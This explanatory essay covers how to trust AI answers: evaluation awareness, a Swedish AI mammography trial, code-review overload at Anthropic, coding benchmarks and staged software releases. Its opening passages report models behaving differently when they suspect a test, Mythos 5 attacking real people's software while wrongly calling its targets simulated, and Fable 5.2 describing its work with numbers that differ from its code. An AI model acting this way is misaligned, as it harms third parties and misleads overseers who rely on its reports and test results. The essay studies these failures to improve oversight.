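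A model that suspects a test may behave no differently, so the 96% figure does not by itself discredit the results. Anthropic has looked inside the model for signs that the suspicion influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because users need the direction to know whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

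Models sometimes do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its performance in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong purpose most often. Test results can therefore overstate or understate how well a model does in real use, depending on what the model thinks the testers want.

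Bad behaviour in a test should still count against a system. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in replays it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspected a test, since it may have behaved well for that reason.

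The institute can avoid much of this problem by auditing real answers instead of setting test questions. As with the bridge's joints, it should pick its sample at random after the oracle has answered. It can then compare the failure rates for real and test answers. If experts find one failure in 1,000 test answers but ten in 1,000 real ones, they should disregard the tests.

Choosing at random which answers to check does not help with answers that experts cannot check, and the oracle may be able to recognise those. Experts must also examine the answer itself, not the oracle's account of it. When peralice first read the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had reported.

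### Fewer readings of mammograms

The best case for earned trust comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested whether AI could safely reduce that work. The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

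Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial enrolled 105,934 women and randomly assigned them to AI-supported screening or the standard two readings. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This is a good independent check because a missed cancer eventually becomes apparent, however the AI or the radiologists read the scan.

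| Measure | With AI | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% above the usual rate. The observed rate was 12% lower. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly passed but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. In the trial, AI-supported screening also detected a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms.

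In January 2026 the medical news service ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. At that rate, screening 50,000 women would take about 56,000 readings instead of 100,000.

This took a great deal of evidence. Interval cancers are so rare that, with 1,000 women in each group, the expected number would have been fewer than two per group, which is too few to compare. Even with more than 50,000 in each group, there were only about 82 in one and 93 in the other. The researchers also had to wait for missed cancers to appear, and they published the result almost five years after the first woman enrolled. That result justified letting the AI replace one of two human readings for some women, with a radiologist still reading every scan.

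Conditions were also unusually favourable for trusting the AI's record. The AI faced the same kind of question every time, and nothing suggests that it could distinguish a trial from ordinary screening or had any reason to behave differently in one. A hospital that used a different product, or used the same one on a very different population, would have less reason to rely on the trial's result.

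The trial could succeed with about 106,000 women because the AI only had to do about as well as radiologists, who already miss some cancers. An institute could run a similar trial for staff rotas or routine diagnoses, where people already do the work and their error rate is known or measurable. For questions that no human can answer, the institute has no usual method to compare with and has to decide for itself what failure rate it can accept. If an answer could kill thousands of people, that rate is likely to be far lower than 80 checks a day could establish.

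## Recognising when checking is overloaded: evidence from software

A failure rate measured last year is a poor guide if the checkers have since become too busy to check properly. This is already a practical problem in software, because AI writes most of the code at some companies and people still have to decide which of its changes to use. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, and somebody reviews it before merging it into the shared code.

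### How a queue grows

Suppose a reviewer needs 12 minutes on average to check a change, and can check 40 in an eight-hour day. If 50 changes arrive each day and the reviewer checks each one in full, the backlog grows by ten a day. After 100 working days it contains 1,000 changes, and a new one waits 25 working days. In general, if A answers arrive each day and people can check H/c of them, the backlog after t days is (A − H/c) × t.

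Waits become long even before arrivals exceed capacity, because changes sometimes arrive in bunches and some take much longer than average to check. If an average of A changes arrive per working day and reviewers can check 40, a standard formula for random arrivals and widely varying review times gives an average of 1/(40 − A) working days from arrival to the end of the check.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time until the check is finished |
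|---|---|
| 20 | 24 minutes |
| 36 | 2 hours |
| 39 | 1 working day |
| 39.9 | 10 working days |
| 50 | Grows without end |

The reviewer can avoid a queue by checking less. To keep up with 50 changes a day, they could cut each review to 9.6 minutes or skip ten changes. With 400 changes a day, each would get 72 seconds. In both cases the backlog stays at zero, so a manager who watches only the backlog would see no problem.

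### Four signs to measure

| Sign | Warning | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest unchecked answer | It rises week after week | A temporary rush |
| Minutes per check | They fall although the answers are no simpler | Better tools, or answers that come with certificates |
| Approval rate | It rises for no known reason | Better answers |
| Share of approved answers that later prove faulty | It rises | People have become better at finding old faults |

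The approval rate is the hardest of these to interpret. In the year to mid-2026, Anthropic's staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often. Claude was probably getting better, but staff would also have corrected it less if they were paying less attention.

A second check can help tell these explanations apart. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 changes in a month. Other experts, who don't know the first verdict, check a random 50 of them in full and reject five. About 10% of the approved changes are probably bad, though with a sample this small the true share could be from about 3% to 22%. If that share rises over several months along with the approval rate, the first reviewers are probably missing more.

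### Review time at Anthropic

Anthropic said in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT used the figure in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The filing also says that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line.

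We can infer from this how much human attention each piece of code gets. If engineers spend as many hours on review as they did in 2024, code that would have got an hour of review then gets 80 seconds now. If they spend four times as many hours, it gets a little over five minutes. These figures are inferences from the volume of code, not measurements of review time. They are also averages, and engineers may closely read the code that handles payments and barely look at the rest.

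The size of the increase is uncertain too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Either output rose more than fivefold in a quarter, or the two figures count different things. An eightfold increase would cut the hour of review to seven and a half minutes. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that their output was about four times as high. If that is roughly right for engineers too, the company now has about twice as much code to review per unit of useful work.

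Individual engineers can ship a very large number of pull requests in a day. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying he shipped 27 one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. If he had spent eight hours on the first day only checking them, he would have had about 18 minutes for each.

Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests that contributors merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates are rough because three AI models made them. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as writing it without AI, one such day creates more than 2.4 hours of checking, and if it takes half as long, more than 12 hours.

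### People as the bottleneck

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for the output of the company's agents. By August, agents that employees ran themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read one week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute, while a week has only 168. Someone who read for 40 hours could get through about 9% of the output. Agents write a great deal that nobody needs to read, so this doesn't mean that 91% of the important output goes unchecked. But checking a program also takes much longer than reading it.

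The agents often have to wait for people. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, says that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead says that 80% of delays came from waiting for people. Some of these agents were presumably waiting for instructions rather than a check.

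These waits are inefficient, but they also limit how fast the backlog grows, because an agent can't add to it while waiting for somebody to respond. If a company lets agents approve one another's work so that they can keep going, it removes this limit without giving its human checkers any more time.

Anthropic's staff have responded by building ways to manage the agents. According to Hochstein, these include an agent that sorts requests from other agents, agents that review one another's output, and performance reviews of agents. Park reports that such work rose from 10% to 22% of the total. It can make checking more efficient, but it also takes time that people could have spent checking.

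The company also uses an automated code reviewer. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* reports that in a test on past failures, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs that had caused outages of the claude.ai website. That is useful, since whatever checks were in place at the time had missed all of these bugs. But the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds, and if it is also a Claude model, it may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

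Checkers may also become less skilled. Some employees told Anthropic that they worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. If that happens, the same hours of review will catch fewer faults, and counting hours will not reveal the decline.

### Whether the code got worse

The best evidence that quality held up comes from the same study of Anthropic's workforce. The researchers compared code that agents wrote with code that people wrote by hand, matching code that the same person had submitted in the same month to the same part of the company's software. They measured how much of it engineers deleted within 90 days, how much they deleted to fix bugs, and how often they reversed a change outright. Park reports no difference in the rates of deletion or reversal.

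This careful comparison counts against the idea that AI-written code is generally worse, but it is weaker evidence that review is keeping up. If engineers now review all code less thoroughly, AI-written and human-written code could both have become worse, and the comparison would still show no difference. It also counts only faults that somebody noticed, mostly within three months. Anthropic did not release the underlying data, so outsiders can't test these possibilities.

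A steady fault rate also means more faults when output grows. Engineers at Anthropic each made 5.1 times as many code submissions as in December 2025. If the share later reversed stayed the same, reversals per engineer also rose about fivefold. Users are affected by the number of faults, so a company would have had to cut its fault rate by about 80% to keep that number constant.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

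Automated tests can replace part of human review, and a computer can run thousands of them in minutes. Each test runs part of a program and compares the result with what the test's author expected. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also consider whether a change fits the rest of the code and whether others will be able to work with it later.

In *Research Update* (2025), the research organisation METR found a wide gap between code that passes tests and code that is ready to merge. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted real tasks from open-source projects and passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. Reviewers then examined 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a project could have merged as it stood.

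In a larger follow-up, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. To measure how strict the maintainers were, the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even after the researchers adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

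Some of the rejected changes had faults in their main function or broke other code, but others were only badly written, so the rejections don't show that the tests missed a serious fault in half of the changes. The agents also had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. The newest models in the study date from late 2025.

Tests can also reject solutions that work. OpenAI notes that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular solution, so a different one may fail.

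### What it takes to automate a maintainer's judgement

Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, tried to turn maintainers' standards into something a computer could apply. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing FrontierCode* how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks for AI models and the criteria for judging the results. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and other solutions get a score that also reflects qualities such as readability.

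One task required a single function to handle every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, but sent the remaining lines directly to the screen. The warnings look the same to a user, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of a long warning would go there.

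The grading combines ordinary tests with other methods. One runs the AI's own tests on the original, faulty program; if they pass, they can't detect the fault. Another limits which files the AI may change. The task's author also tests the grading criteria by trying to get a deliberately bad solution past them, then writing a good but unusual one to see whether they wrongly reject it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applied stricter standards to larger tasks. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These scores probably understate the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Since no solution can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have passed every blocker.

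Stricter checks also revealed differences that easier ones had hidden. Meta's Muse Wonder was less than eight points behind Opus 5.5 on the previous version of the benchmark, but 21 points behind on the new one. A team that used the easier version to choose between them might have thought their output needed about the same amount of review.

Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. That wouldn't be worthwhile for a change that somebody could review in an hour, but it may be for a benchmark that will be used to judge hundreds of attempts. A company can't write criteria this detailed for each of its daily changes, because they are mostly different from one another. It can reuse only general criteria, such as rules about which files an agent may touch.

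Human approval can also miss errors. In 80% of the new tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project had merged. Some of these differences may come from how Cognition adapted the task, but its reviews often found unusual cases that the original code handled badly.

### When AI finds the flaws

Security reports are another set of answers that maintainers have to check. During Cognition's reviews, an AI agent found a security flaw in code that a project was already using. People at the company confirmed the flaw before reporting it to the maintainers. Many people who send reports skip that step, so the maintainers have to find out whether the flaw is real.

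The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but that the share had fallen below 5% in 2025 as many poor AI-written reports arrived. The maintainers were then reading more than 20 reports for each real flaw, up from fewer than seven. Ending the payments gave people less reason to send reports they had not checked.

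Accurate reports also create a backlog, because somebody has to repair each flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic said that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. That was an early count, and people still had to confirm many of the flaws before telling the maintainers about them. But it shows how much faster discovery can be than confirmation and repair. If an AI finds 100 flaws a week, people confirm 20 and maintainers repair ten, a faster AI won't make the software safer. It could make the software less safe if attackers use similar tools to find the flaws that are waiting for repair.

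### Staged release and quick reversal

Software companies can tolerate lighter review partly because they can release a change in stages. They first give it to a small share of users and watch for errors. If something goes wrong, they restore the previous version.

Suppose a service has a million users and releases a change to 1% of them for a day. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 will affect about ten of them, instead of the 1,000 it would affect in a full release. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first group, so it will probably be included in the full release, but it should affect only about ten people there.

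If the company releases 100 changes together and something breaks, its engineers also have to find which one caused the fault. They can remove half of the changes, see whether the fault disappears, and repeat this with the half that caused it. If only one change caused the fault, this takes at most seven rounds, which a computer can often run automatically.

These methods let a company increase its output without increasing human review to match, as long as faults are visible and reversible. AI can also speed up the repairs. The Executive Brief reports that more than 800 fixes by Claude sharply reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service for developers. That reduction and the steady rate of reversals are the best evidence that producing more code need not make software worse.

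In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers all over the world at once, instead of in stages, after an automated check had passed it. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing the update did not restart them, and technicians had to repair many by hand.

A staged release would probably have caught that fault, because computers crashed immediately. But it would not catch a change that secretly copies customers' data, or one that a hostile system has written to work normally until everyone is using it.

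### How overload can go unnoticed

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example used to receive 40 changes a day and now receives 100. To keep up, they cut each review from 12 minutes to 4.8. The share of faulty changes stays at 4%, but the reviewer now misses half of them instead of 10%. The number of faulty changes that get through rises from about one a week to two a day.

The clearest early warning is the fall in minutes per check. The usual figures would not cause alarm. There is no backlog, and the approval rate rises from 96.4% to 98%, which looks like a slight improvement in the code. If faults take 60 working days to show up, the number of complaints also stays the same for nearly three months, and by then about 120 new faults are in use.

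An institute that uses an oracle can make overload easier to see by setting a minimum time for each type of check and letting the queue grow when the experts can't keep up. It can then stop asking new questions once the oldest unchecked answer has waited for, say, ten days. Staff will be tempted to use unchecked answers, which is another reason to count the answers they use.
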